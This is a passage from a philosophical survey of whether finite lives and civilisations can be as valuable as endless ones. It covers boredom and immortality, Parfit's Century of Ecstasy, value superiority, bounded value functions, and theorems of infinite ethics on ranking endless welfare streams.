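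All sides are guessing how people would feel after thousands of years. Nagel could not imagine becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored. Greene tries to avoid such guesses by arguing that if states of mind depend on states of the brain, sufficiently advanced medicine could adjust whatever produces boredom. Doctors already treat depression with drugs, and we do not think a patient who recovers has become someone else. A defender of Williams would have to show that actually becoming bored is essential to remaining the same person, which is hard to believe. But Greene's reply may prove too much, since the same medicine could make someone content to carve table legs for ever, like Peer in Egan's novel.

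Greene's main reply, which requires no medicine, is that an experience feels stale only if you remember having had it before. A longer life doesn't require a larger memory, though Williams imagined immortals as "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". Suppose a woman's memories fade completely within 300 years, and the experiences that suit her character take 1,000 years to go through. She can repeat the cycle for ever without changing her character, and every experience will seem new.

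If she forgets, she faces the other half of the dilemma, because her distant future may have no connection to her present aims. Greene answers that her memory fades gradually. This century she remembers the last one, and in the last one she remembered the one before, so overlapping memories link her to her earliest years even though she can no longer recall them. These links give her a reason in every century to want the next, but much less reason today to want the ten-thousandth, when she will remember none of the people and projects she now cares about. She might therefore always have good reason to go on living without ever having a reason to want an infinite life. She needs only Aristotle's potential infinite, in which there is always another day to come.

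### Scheffler on the need for a limit

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argued that endless life would undermine our values even if nobody found it boring. He held that we understand health, safety and gain only in contrast to illness, danger and loss, and that we always make decisions with limited time. Richard Wollheim had made a similar point about choice in 1984, arguing that immortals would ask only which thing to do first, not which to do at all. They would decide by looking for a favourable opportunity, so weather reports, he wrote, "would gain an immense importance in our lives".

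A person who cannot die can still be harmed, though part of Scheffler's argument assumes otherwise. A broken leg hurts for weeks, even if endless weeks will follow, and an immortal can lose a mortal friend. The part of his argument about time is harder to answer, and Greene offers several ways time could be scarce without death. An immortal might care less about the distant future. Someone who gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away would make choices as if they had a thousand years to live. Many philosophers think it irrational to prefer the near future, so Greene doesn't rely on this alone. Immortals could also devote themselves to helping mortals, whose time is short.

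His boldest example is a person who lives an ordinary life but, instead of dying, enters a machine that gives her endless pleasure. If what she does outside the machine matters more than what happens inside it, she has the same reason as a mortal to use her time outside well. And if death doesn't cancel the value of what a mortal did before it, it is hard to see why endless pleasure would cancel the value of what she did. The example shows that a valuable life need not end in death. But her time outside is scarce only because the important part of her life is finite, which suggests that some kind of limit may be useful.

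The philosopher Niko Kolodny observed that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they have little grasp of their own mortality. People can evidently value things without thinking about death. Scheffler could reply that children's attitudes are appropriate because their time is limited, whether or not they know it. That would be a much stronger claim than a psychological one about how people value things, and it would need its own argument.

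### Which objections apply to a very long life?

According to a discussion published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Scheffler objects that Williams's argument applies as much to a very long life as to an immortal one. Elina tires of life after 342 years, though nobody knows whether a real person would. If someone's character allows 1,000 years of new experiences and their memory is perfect, they will have exhausted those experiences long before a million years have passed, and will be bored whether they then die or live on. Williams's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a vast finite life to an endless one.

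Scheffler's argument applies strictly only to a life with no end, but a very long life would raise nearly the same problem. A person with a trillion years to live could put off a decision for a million years and lose only a millionth of their life, the same fraction that a person with eighty years loses in 42 minutes. If scarcity is what makes choices serious, most choices in the trillion-year life would matter little, even though its time would still be limited.

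Neither argument counts against a civilisation of mortal people, however long it lasts. If each person lived for eighty years, none would have time to exhaust their interests, even if the civilisation used all of the galaxy's 4 × 10⁸⁹ brain-years. They would still face the question that tormented Tolstoy, on a larger scale, because a finite civilisation must have a last generation.

### If extinction is certain, why does the date matter?

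Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. Some generation has to be last, and it will face the same losses whether it lives in the next century or a million years from now. Postponing extinction changes who suffers those losses, but from a timeless point of view, it isn't obvious why a later date should be better.

On one view, a future that lasts longer is better because it contains more good lives. If ten billion people live in each century, a further million years adds a hundred trillion lives, and on the total view this makes the outcome better if those lives are good. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because they think we have reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people. According to Queen's University, Owen Clifton raises a further objection in a paper on whether the value of rational activity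 explains what is bad about extinction. Losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though the dystopia could contain more happiness in total. For example, two trillion people at a welfare level of 1 have twice the total welfare of ten billion people at a level of 100.

The appeal to added lives also doesn't make the date a civilisation ends important in itself. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that this appeal favours a single enormous generation over a trillion smaller ones if the single generation has more total wellbeing. A civilisation with a fixed store of energy might support the same amount of thought in a short future as in a long one, and the two futures would then be equally good on the total view.

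Knutzen builds a different answer on a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can bring it closer. Art has no such goal, so people can continue it but not finish it. Knutzen calls the value of continuing something "perpetuation-value" and the value of moving towards completion "progress-value". Extinction before the work is done would destroy progress-value even if adding happy lives has no value.

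To separate this value from welfare, Knutzen compares a long future of little cultural achievement with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer future has more total welfare, but Knutzen finds the shorter one more meaningful. A critic might say that a pattern of achievement that benefits nobody is pointless, like a chain of lights that people arrange to look beautiful from space but no one will ever see. Knutzen partly sympathises with this worry but replies that the lights are good for nothing, whereas understanding nature is a real good that people take part in and care about.

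On this account, the date of extinction matters only until humanity finishes its important projects. Knutzen accepts that other reasons would have to explain why extinction after that was still bad. Lenman could object that human history has no natural shape for an early end to spoil, but Knutzen doesn't need one, because the goals come from projects that people happened to start. But if Deutsch is right that every good explanation exposes new problems, science will never be complete, and any finite future can offer only further progress.

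Scheffler gives up the timeless point of view that creates the puzzle. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018) he argues that people alive now have four kinds of reason to want successors. They love humanity, their own projects depend on others to continue them, they want the things they value to survive, and they have a kind of reciprocal relation with those who come after them. People living at any time would have such reasons to hope that extinction is not close. Hilary Greaves objected that if the dependence of our own projects on successors is a self-interested reason, it is trivial compared with the happiness of quadrillions of future people. Knutzen adds that Scheffler's reasons mostly favour preserving what people already value, so a culture that never changed would satisfy those reasons.

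It is less clear how many successors Scheffler's reasons require. If a generation's projects are worthwhile only when the next generation's are too, then the last generation's projects are not worthwhile, because it has no successors. Neither are those of the generation before it, and so on back to the first, which would lead again to Craig's conclusion. But if people need only a few centuries of successors, the approach of extinction affects only the projects of the final few centuries.

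Scheffler noticed that people respond very differently to imminent and distant extinction. In the film *Annie Hall*, the boy Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh at him, but they would be less likely to laugh at a scientist who abandoned a fifty-year research programme because humanity had ten years left. This suggests that most human projects need a future long enough to finish them or pass them on, which a finite future can provide for nearly everyone in it.

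### Longer, endless and worthless

Arguments about endings often conflate three claims: that longer is better, that endless is best, and that a finite span has no value. Someone could think that every extra year improves a life and still reject immortality. If Scheffler is right, a million good years might be better than a thousand, and a billion better still, while a life with no limit is worse than any of them. Even among finite lives, longer may be better only up to a point. According to Greene, David Blumenfeld thought it reasonable to stop living once real novelty had run out, although going on would not destroy the value of what had come before.

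Someone could also want eternity and be indifferent to everything shorter. Craig's essay cites Jean-Paul Sartre's observation that several hours or several years make no difference once you have lost eternity. On that view, a longer finite life is no better than a shorter one, yet an endless life might be better than both.

The claim that a finite span has no value is much harder to accept, because it makes a civilisation that lasts a billion years no better than one that ends tomorrow. Anyone who would postpone extinction for the sake of the extra time must reject it. The claim also threatens the value of endless futures, since they consist of finite centuries. If each century is worth nothing, then on the total view the whole is worth nothing too, because any number of zeros adds up to zero. Someone could reply that only the endless whole has value, but nobody would ever have lived through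 all of it.

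## Can a finite good equal or outweigh an endless one?

If each good century is worth something, an endless run of equally good centuries seems certain to be worth more than any finite number of them. An endless run may be worth more even if its centuries are much worse. Philosophers have tested this idea by comparing a short, splendid life with a dull one that lasts as long as you like.

### A century of ecstasy or a drab eternity

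In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, Parfit (2004) imagined a choice between two futures. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live for another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he would live for ever, with nothing bad in his life and nothing good except "muzak and potatoes", so each day would be only just worth living. Parfit thought the century would be the better future, and he preferred it.

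J. M. E. McTaggart had compared a similar pair of lives in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). One lasts a million years and is outstandingly good, while the other is like an oyster's, with hardly any consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it went on long enough. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but saw no reason to trust their reaction.

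Roger Crisp turned the oyster into a story in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul waiting in heaven can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, an angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

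If value simply adds up over time, a long enough drab life, like the oyster's, is better than Parfit's century of ecstasy. Suppose one day of ecstasy is worth a million drab days. The century is then worth 100 million drab years, and any longer drab life is better. If a day of ecstasy is worth a trillion drab days, the drab life has to last more than 100 trillion years, but at any finite ratio some length is enough. The same reasoning applies to civilisations. If the Milky Way supported 4 × 10⁸⁹ brain-years of splendid thought, a single drab mind whose years were each worth a trillionth as much would have produced more total value after 4 × 10¹⁰¹ years.

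Someone who prefers a century of ecstasy to an endless drab life can deny that any number of drab days can be worth as much as the ecstasy, hold that there is a limit to how much value can accumulate, or argue that the universe offers no endless good.

### Goods that no amount of a lesser good can match

Parfit held that the century would be better "in an essentially qualitative way", so that no amount of drab value could be as good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, define two relations of this kind:

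- One good is weakly superior to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other.
- One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other.

With most goods, enough of the lesser one can outweigh the better one. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would probably change their mind if the Copenhagen holiday were long enough. But the philosopher James Griffin thought that fifty years of close relationships, understanding, beauty and accomplishment outrank any number of years at a level barely worth living. This is a claim of weak superiority, because it leaves open whether a single hour of the better life would also outrank them.

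"Any amount" in these definitions means any finite amount, so a good that is better than every finite stretch of drab life need not be better than an endless one. Similarly, 1 is greater than every partial sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, but equal to the sum of the whole series. Suppose we also assume that if something is better than every finite stretch of a life, the endless life is not better than it. Then a hundred years of ecstasy are at least as good as the Drab Eternity, and a hundred and one years are better. Parfit did not need this assumption because he applied his claim directly to the endless life.

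Superiority can favour a finite life over an endless one only if the endless life is drab throughout. Parfit found a vast population of lives barely worth living less repugnant if each life contained one of the best experiences. If an endless, otherwise drab life includes one day of ecstasy every million years, then after about 36.5 billion years it will have contained as many ecstatic days as a century of ecstasy, with endlessly more to come. Superiority can therefore show that a finite good is better than an endless supply of something inferior, but not that a finite amount of a good equals an endless amount of the same good.

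Parfit also saw the main difficulty, which is that Mozart and muzak seem to be in quite different categories, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down. He admitted that his view seemed to him "at times, crazy". Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that in any finite chain of goods whose first member is weakly superior to its last, at least one member is weakly superior to the next. Their proof assumes that any two amounts can be compared, and that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

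Three goods are enough to show why:

1. Suppose some amount of Mozart, say 100 hours, is better than any amount of muzak.
2. If Mozart is not weakly superior to Haydn, then enough Haydn, say 1,000 hours, is at least as good as those 100 hours of Mozart.
3. Those 1,000 hours of Haydn are then better than any amount of muzak, so Haydn is weakly superior to muzak.

Superiority must therefore appear either between Mozart and Haydn or between Haydn and muzak. If someone inserts another composer into the wider gap, the same argument applies, however finely they divide the scale.

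Critics find this hard to accept because neighbouring goods can be almost indistinguishable. Suppose pleasures came in a thousand grades of intensity. For some grade, perhaps the 613th, enough years at that grade would be better than any number of years at the 612th, even though hardly anyone could tell the two grades apart. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg concluded from a similar argument that no such breaks in value exist.

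Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that Ryberg had strong superiority in mind, and that a chain of goods can lead from one good to a strongly inferior one without any good in the chain being strongly superior to the next. They imagine three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, and suppose that each extra copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before. One copy of the first object is then better than any number of copies of the third, which are always worth less than 4 in total. But enough copies of the second are better than one copy of the first, because their total value approaches 6, and enough copies of the third are better than one copy of the second, because their total approaches 4. Each object is only weakly superior to the next, and by a modest margin. Two copies of the first are worth 7.5, while any number of the second are worth less than 6, and two copies of the second are worth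 4.5, while any number of the third are worth less than 4. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that we can either reject superiority altogether or accept that it sometimes holds between goods that differ only slightly. They suggest that slight differences are less troubling for goods such as achievement than for pleasures that differ only in intensity.

This reply works only if extra copies lose value. Suppose instead that swapping part of a whole for something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that the distinction between weak and strong superiority then disappears. In Parfit's case, if some number k of drab days were at least as good as one day of ecstasy, we could replace each of the century's 36,525 days in turn with k drab days without ever making the life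 worse. The result would be a finite drab life at least as good as the century, which contradicts the claim that no amount of drab life is as good. So a single day of ecstasy must be better than any number of drab days. If we count in minutes instead, the same argument shows that a single minute of ecstasy must be too. Many people who would choose the century over the eternity would hesitate to choose one ecstatic minute over a billion drab years.

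To accept the claim about the century but not the one about the minute, a defender of superiority has to say that the value of a day depends on what else the life contains. This is reasonable for lives, since a first reading of a great novel is worth more than a fiftieth. Denying that all amounts can be compared helps less, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the chain would still contain two neighbours where no amount of the second is better than a certain amount of the first. Larry Temkin has questioned the other assumption, that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, but without it a set of futures may have no best member.

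### Value with a ceiling

Ceilings and superiority are closely connected. Karsten Klint Jensen proved that if ordinary numbers can represent a ranking, and some good is weakly superior to drab days, then the value of more and more drab days must approach a finite limit. A bounded value function sets a limit of this kind on all good things together. A simple one is

V(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/N)

where n is the amount of good, measured for example in years of happy life, and N is the amount that brings us halfway to the ceiling of 1.

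| Amount of good so far | Value so far | What an endless remainder would add |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10N | 0.999 | about 0.001 |
| 20N | 0.999999 | about 0.000001 |
| 50N | more than 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

The endless future has a value of exactly 1, and a future that stops after 50N falls short by less than one part in 10¹⁵. The galaxy's 4 × 10⁸⁹ brain-years would reach 50N if N is at most 8 × 10⁸⁷. On this function, a finite future can be nearly as good as an endless one, but never equally good. Exact equality needs a cap that a finite future can reach. For instance, if value rises steadily up to N and then stops rising, a finite future that reaches N equals an endless one, but nothing after that point adds value, however good it is.

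If all goods share a ceiling of 1, the Drab Eternity is still worth more than Parfit's century, because it adds up without limit and its value rises to that ceiling. The century is worth more only if drab goods have a lower ceiling of their own. For example, if N is a hundred years for ecstasy, the century is worth 0.5, which is more than an endless drab life is worth if its ceiling is 0.1. Goods in between can have ceilings of 0.11, 0.12 and so on. Superiority between neighbours then looks less mysterious, because it means only that enough of one good is worth slightly more than an endless supply of the next best.

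Under a bounded function, vast losses near the ceiling hardly matter. Suppose N is 10¹⁸ years of happy life, and a civilisation has 50N instead of 100N. It loses 5 × 10¹⁹ years of happy life, but the value of its future falls by less than 10⁻¹⁵. Its first 1,280 happy years, about sixteen lifetimes, added the same amount of value.

The same flatness leads to caution that can look absurd. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) lists extreme risk aversion in very good outcomes among the drawbacks of limiting value. Under the function above, a civilisation sure of 10N should refuse a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of an endless future and a 0.1 per cent chance of immediate extinction, because its guaranteed value is already slightly above 0.999. A civilisation sure of 50N should refuse even if the risk of extinction is only one in 10¹⁵.

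A ceiling on the whole universe also makes our future's value depend on lives we will never encounter. Beckstead raises what he calls the Aliens Objection to capped views. If distant civilisations already contain an amount E of good, then on the function above, n further units from us add only

2^(−E/N) × (1 − 2^(−n/N))

If E is 50N, even an endless human future would add less than 10⁻¹⁵. The first factor applies equally to everything we might do, so it doesn't change how our options rank, but it shrinks their value relative to any reason outside the formula, such as a promise. It also means that someone who thinks it equally likely that we are alone and that 50N exists elsewhere should decide almost entirely as if we were alone. If the universe already contains endless good, its value is at the ceiling and we can add nothing.

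*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, compares bounded and unbounded views by asking how easily a future could achieve most of the value open to it. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and so is better than an even chance of the best future or extinction. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would be worth only one 20-billionth of the best future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are just as demanding as unbounded ones, although a low ceiling on value seems much easier to approach, since a flourishing civilisation around one star might already be more than halfway there.

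They first consider ceilings on the value of the whole universe. Humanity's contribution to that total is probably tiny, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, so they conclude that value would in practice still grow in proportion to our resources. This is true only of some curves, so their argument needs an assumption about the curve as well as a large universe. On the bounded function n/(n + N), with 1,000N already existing elsewhere, doubling our contribution from N to 2N almost doubles the value we add. But on the exponential function, the same doubling raises the value we add by only half, however much exists elsewhere, because how sharply the curve bends depends only on N.

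A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. This removes the aliens from the calculation, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it can lead us to choose an act that gives the world worse prospects. Suppose N is 10, and the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good. One act would add 10 units either way, for a total of 10 or 20. Another would add 21 units if the rest of the universe contains 0 and 1 unit if it contains 10, for a total of 21 or 11. The second act is better for the world, since it gives an even chance of 11 or 21 rather than 10 or 20. But if we put only our own contribution into the formula, the first act scores 0.5 and the second about 0.42.

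The treatment of bad things matters even more. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish views that subtract bads from goods and then limit the total from views that limit each separately. Subtracting first lets tiny changes have a large effect on the total. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a larger number of happy ones, the total would be 0, and adding one flourishing solar system would raise it to 0.5. Separate limits have the opposite fault. Suppose one solar system's worth of good counts for 0.5 and the same amount of bad counts for −0.5. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could then lose half its value because of what happened around one of them.

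Separate limits on good and bad, applied over time, can make a finite future much better than an endless one. Suppose a civilisation produces one unit of bad for every million units of good, and each side follows the exponential formula with the same N. After it has produced 20N of good, its goods are almost at their limit, its bads subtract almost nothing, and its total value is within 0.002 per cent of the maximum. If it continues for ever in the same proportions, the bads reach their own limit and the total falls to 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that bads have a limit, because extra suffering would then eventually count for almost nothing, an objection that also applies to the Saturation View. Without a limit on bads, the endless civilisation becomes infinitely bad, although all but a millionth of what it produces is good.

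Their survey assumes that we can compare all possible futures and gamble on them consistently, which they call a substantive assumption. Given that assumption, they find that a good future is easy to achieve only on a narrow group of views, which subtract bads from goods and then place a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. More views with a ceiling can support the claim that a finite future could be nearly as good as an endless one, because the finite future need only be large enough to approach the ceiling and almost free of suffering. It is therefore easier to defend this claim in theory than to achieve such a future.

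### Does the universe offer an endless good?

Sandberg and Manheim leave plain addition alone and argue that it will never have an infinite total to deal with. Someone who thinks an endless good future would be better than any finite one could accept all their premises and simply regret what physics allows. The argument depends on four claims:

- Any decision can affect only a finite amount of matter and energy for a finite time, because accelerating expansion puts the rest of the universe out of reach and matter eventually decays.
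- A finite region can be in only finitely many different physical states.
- Value is either a feature of those states or something that physical minds assign to them.
- Ethics is about choices, so the only value that matters to it is value that some choice could change.

It follows that the best state anyone could bring about is only finitely many steps better than the worst. Sandberg and Manheim argue that even if someone regards one good as infinitely better than another, finite numbers can express that ranking as long as supplies are limited. For example, someone might hold that any amount of good A is better than any amount of goods B and C together, and that any amount of B is better than any amount of C. If at most M units of each can exist, we can give a unit of C the weight 1, a unit of B the weight M + 1 and a unit of A the weight (M + 1)².

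With M = 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, so the total works like a three-digit number. Nine units of B and nine of C add up to 99, which is less than one unit of A. In general, the full supply of B and C is worth M(M + 1) + M, which is one less than A's weight of (M + 1)². The paper gives A's weight as M² + 1, which is too small. With M = 1, the weights would be 1, 2 and 2, so A would only tie with B and would lose to B and C together. Using (M + 1)² instead fixes the argument and leaves its conclusion unchanged.

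Their own illustration uses human lives, bananas and blueberries. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas or 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries. Even if no number of bananas is worth a life and no number of blueberries is worth a banana, a life needs to count for only about 6 × 10⁸⁸ blueberries.

The method fails for Parfit's eternity, because the number of drab days has no maximum, so there is no M. Gambles are also a problem, because someone who thinks A is infinitely better than C would prefer any chance of A, however small, to a certain C. With M = 1 and corrected weights of 1, 2 and 4, a 10 per cent chance of A is worth only 0.4, less than a certain C. Sandberg and Manheim respond that some probabilities are too small to be meaningful. They imagine a man who gives himself a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving $100 billion. No bank statement or newspaper report could convince him that he had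 received it, because a forgery or a delusion would always be more likely. Coin tosses weaken the example, since any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet watching the coin is enough to convince us that it occurred. But the limit they propose is one over the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, which is far smaller than either figure.

The most serious objection is that the physics might be wrong. In the discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value* (2021), an online post about the paper, one reader put the chance that physics allows infinities at more than 0.1 per cent, which would be enough to make the expected value infinite. Sandberg and Manheim concede that they cannot refute this, but reply that the usual reasons for maximising expected value do not apply. A gambler who takes many favourable bets can expect to come out ahead in the long run,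 but the laws of physics are a single bet that nobody can repeat or hedge. That may be a good reason not to let the possibility dominate every decision, but it doesn't make the possible value finite. In a later comment on the post, one of the paper's authors said that the work "settles an important practical question", but it does so only for people willing to set such possibilities aside.

Sandberg and Manheim wrote in 2021, before the DESI results, that there was no evidence for or against dark energy that changes over time. If dark energy does fade to zero, a civilisation could keep reaching new matter, and the first premise would depend on whether matter decays.

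The fourth premise excludes value that exists but lies beyond our influence. An infinite universe might already contain endless good lives. Sandberg and Manheim answer that our choices would still make only a finite difference to it. That matters for how we should act, but not for whether a finite good can equal an endless one. They also consider Boltzmann brains, which are minds that might form from random fluctuations long after everything else had decayed. In endless time there could be infinitely many of them, and nothing we do now could change what they experience. They allow one exception. Destroying space itself, for example by triggering the collapse of an unstable vacuum, would prevent all of these minds from existing. If their experiences count, that choice would have infinite stakes.

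## How can two endless futures be compared?

If endless goods are possible, we need a way to compare one endless future with another. Suppose one contains 2 units of value every day for ever and another contains 1. The first seems better, because it is better on every day. But both totals are infinite, so we can't show that it is better by adding up the value. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), economists discovered this puzzle first, and philosophers later rediscovered it twice.

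In an infinite universe, the puzzle affects ordinary choices too. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines that you can save either one person or five others, while infinitely many people elsewhere have good lives whatever you do. The total value is infinite either way, but saving the five is clearly better.

### Running totals and differences

In 1965 the economists Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi each proposed comparing running totals instead of final ones, a method now known as overtaking. As Ord (2025) defines it in *Evaluating the Infinite*, stream x is better than stream y if there is some day T such that, on every later day t,

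x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ > y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ.

After t days the stream of 2s is ahead by t units, so it is better. A stream can also be better despite a worse start. The running total of 0, 2, 2, 2, … is behind that of 1, 1, 1, 1, … on day 1, level on day 2 and ahead from day 3 onwards.

Overtaking cannot rank two streams if their running totals keep passing each other. The streams 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … have running totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, so each is ahead by 1 on alternate days. A looser version of the rule counts a stream as at least as good as another if, from some day on, its running total is never lower. This version ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, while strict overtaking leaves them unranked because their totals are equal every second day.

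Both versions need a first day from which to start counting. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan extended the idea in 1997 to value spread through space, which has no natural starting point. To compare two worlds, we choose any bounded region, let it grow evenly in all directions, and add up the value inside it in each world as it grows. One world is better if its total eventually stays ahead, whichever region we start from.

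Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe a more cautious rule that doesn't require ordering the value locations. The rule, which they call Sum of Differences, subtracts one world's value from the other's at each location, then adds up the results. They illustrate it with two worlds that differ at only three locations.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | All later locations |
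|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 each |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 each |

The differences add up to 1, so World A is better, although both worlds contain infinite value. The rule applies only if adding the differences in any order gives the same answer, as it does for 2 a day and 1 a day, where every difference is 1. The rule therefore can't compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the differences alternate between +1 and −1 forever and different orders give different totals.

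Tarsney and Wilkinson report that almost every theory that extends addition to infinite worlds implies this rule. Under it, anyone whose act changes only finitely many locations can ignore the rest of the universe, so saving five people is better than saving one.

Sum of Differences can also compare a finite future with an endless one, because it assigns value 0 to any location that doesn't exist. Anyone who accepts this rule and sets no upper limit on value must therefore rank Parfit's Drab Eternity above his Century of Ecstasy.

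### Pareto against impartiality

Suppose there is one person for every whole number, including the negative ones. In the first world, everybody from person 0 upwards has welfare 1 and everybody else has welfare 0. In the second, the people with welfare 1 start at person 1. The first world is better for person 0 and the same for everybody else, so it ranks higher under Pareto.

Full anonymity is the principle that it never matters who has which level of welfare, however many people trade places. If each person's welfare moves to the next person, the world that starts at 0 turns into the world that starts at 1. Full anonymity therefore implies that the two worlds are equally good, which contradicts Pareto.

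*Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell, 2018) gives a starker example, adapted from Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero. There is one person for every whole number, including zero and the negatives, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone gains one unit, the new world still has exactly one person at each welfare level, so full anonymity implies that it is no better than the old one. This contradicts even a weak form of Pareto, under which a change is an improvement if everyone gains.

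Most theorists keep Pareto and accept only finite anonymity, which covers swaps among finitely many people or dates. These two principles never conflict, because a finite swap that makes one person worse off must make someone else better off, so Pareto does not rank the two worlds.

Finite anonymity may be too weak to guarantee impartiality. Luc Lauwers pointed out that it permits a rule that values a stream only by the level its even-numbered days approach. On that rule, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is as good as 5, 1, 5, 1, …. Lauwers proposed a stronger condition, under which a stream remains equally good if we cut it into blocks of equal length and rearrange the days within every block. With blocks of two days, this makes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equally good. The condition is consistent with Pareto, but it rules out the looser version of overtaking.

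Ord points out that Pareto, when applied to dates, also implies that delay can make a future worse. If we put a neutral day in front of the stream 1, 2, 3, …, it becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, …. Taking one unit away from every day would give the same stream, so Pareto ranks the delayed future as worse, even though every good day still arrives.

### What no ranking can do

Three theorems show what else a ranking must lack if it satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Under strong Pareto, one stream is better than another if it is no worse on any date and better on at least one.

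- Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that, if daily values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no complete ranking that satisfies both principles is continuous. Continuity here means that if one stream is strictly better than another, it remains better after any sufficiently small change to the daily values.
- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no ranking that satisfies both principles can be expressed in real numbers, with a higher number for every better stream. This is true even without continuity.
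- William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) proved that nobody can explicitly describe a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both principles. Lauwers showed that this is true even if the only possible values are 0 and 1.

An example shows why Diamond's theorem is true. Suppose one stream starts 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 and another starts 1, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, and they are identical from then on. The second stream is better by Pareto. By finite anonymity, we can rearrange its opening as ¼, ½, ¾, 1, 1 without changing how good it is, and it is then within ¼ of the first stream on every day. If the shared part contains every fraction between 0 and 1, we can do the same in steps of a hundredth or a millionth and bring the streams as close together as we like. Continuity then implies that the second stream is not better, which contradicts Pareto.

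Basu and Mitra's theorem is easier to understand with a simpler example of a ranking that cannot be turned into scores. Suppose we rank the points on a map by how far east they are, and break ties by how far north they are. Each north–south line then needs its own separate interval of scores, and every interval contains a fraction. There are more such lines than there are fractions, so no set of scores will work. Basu and Mitra found the same kind of shortage of fractions when they tried to score infinite streams. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports a later result that scores remain impossible when each date has only two possible values, even if Pareto applies only to improvements on infinitely many dates.

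Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows a mathematician to assume infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. Zame and Lauwers showed that every such proof needs a similar assumption. Tarsney and Wilkinson object that such a ranking would contain infinitely many brute facts about value, which no principle explains.

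In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) studied a weaker form of Pareto, which ranks one stream above another if it is no worse on any date and better on all but finitely many. They proved that a scoring rule can satisfy this principle and finite anonymity exactly when the possible daily values contain no subset ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers, which run on without end in both directions. The values 1, 2, 3, … meet this condition, but the values between 0 and 1 do not, because they include …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, …. When the condition fails, nobody can explicitly describe even a complete ranking without scores satisfying both principles. Whether weak Pareto is enough to rule out an explicit ranking therefore depends on the range of possible values, although Tarsney and Wilkinson state the theorem of Zame and Lauwers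 as though it were always enough.

When each day's value is a positive whole number, Dubey and Laguzzi's rule counts the days at the lowest level in each stream and ranks the stream with fewer higher. If the counts are equal, it moves up to the next level, and it stops at the first level that occurs infinitely often in both streams. The rule satisfies even full anonymity, but its rankings are extreme. It ranks an endless run of 2s above a single 1 followed by a million every day for ever. It also ranks a stream with a 1 once every million years and a million on all other days no higher than an endless run of 1s.

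### People or places?

Every principle so far can be applied to people or to times, and the choice can reverse which of two futures ranks higher. In 1995 James Cain imagined an infinite universe of immortal people who never move. A sphere one foot across appears among them, and its diameter grows by a foot a year. Everyone inside it suffers and everyone outside it is happy. At any time, finitely many people suffer while infinitely many are happy. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, so someone 100 feet from the centre is happy for 199 years and then suffers for ever.

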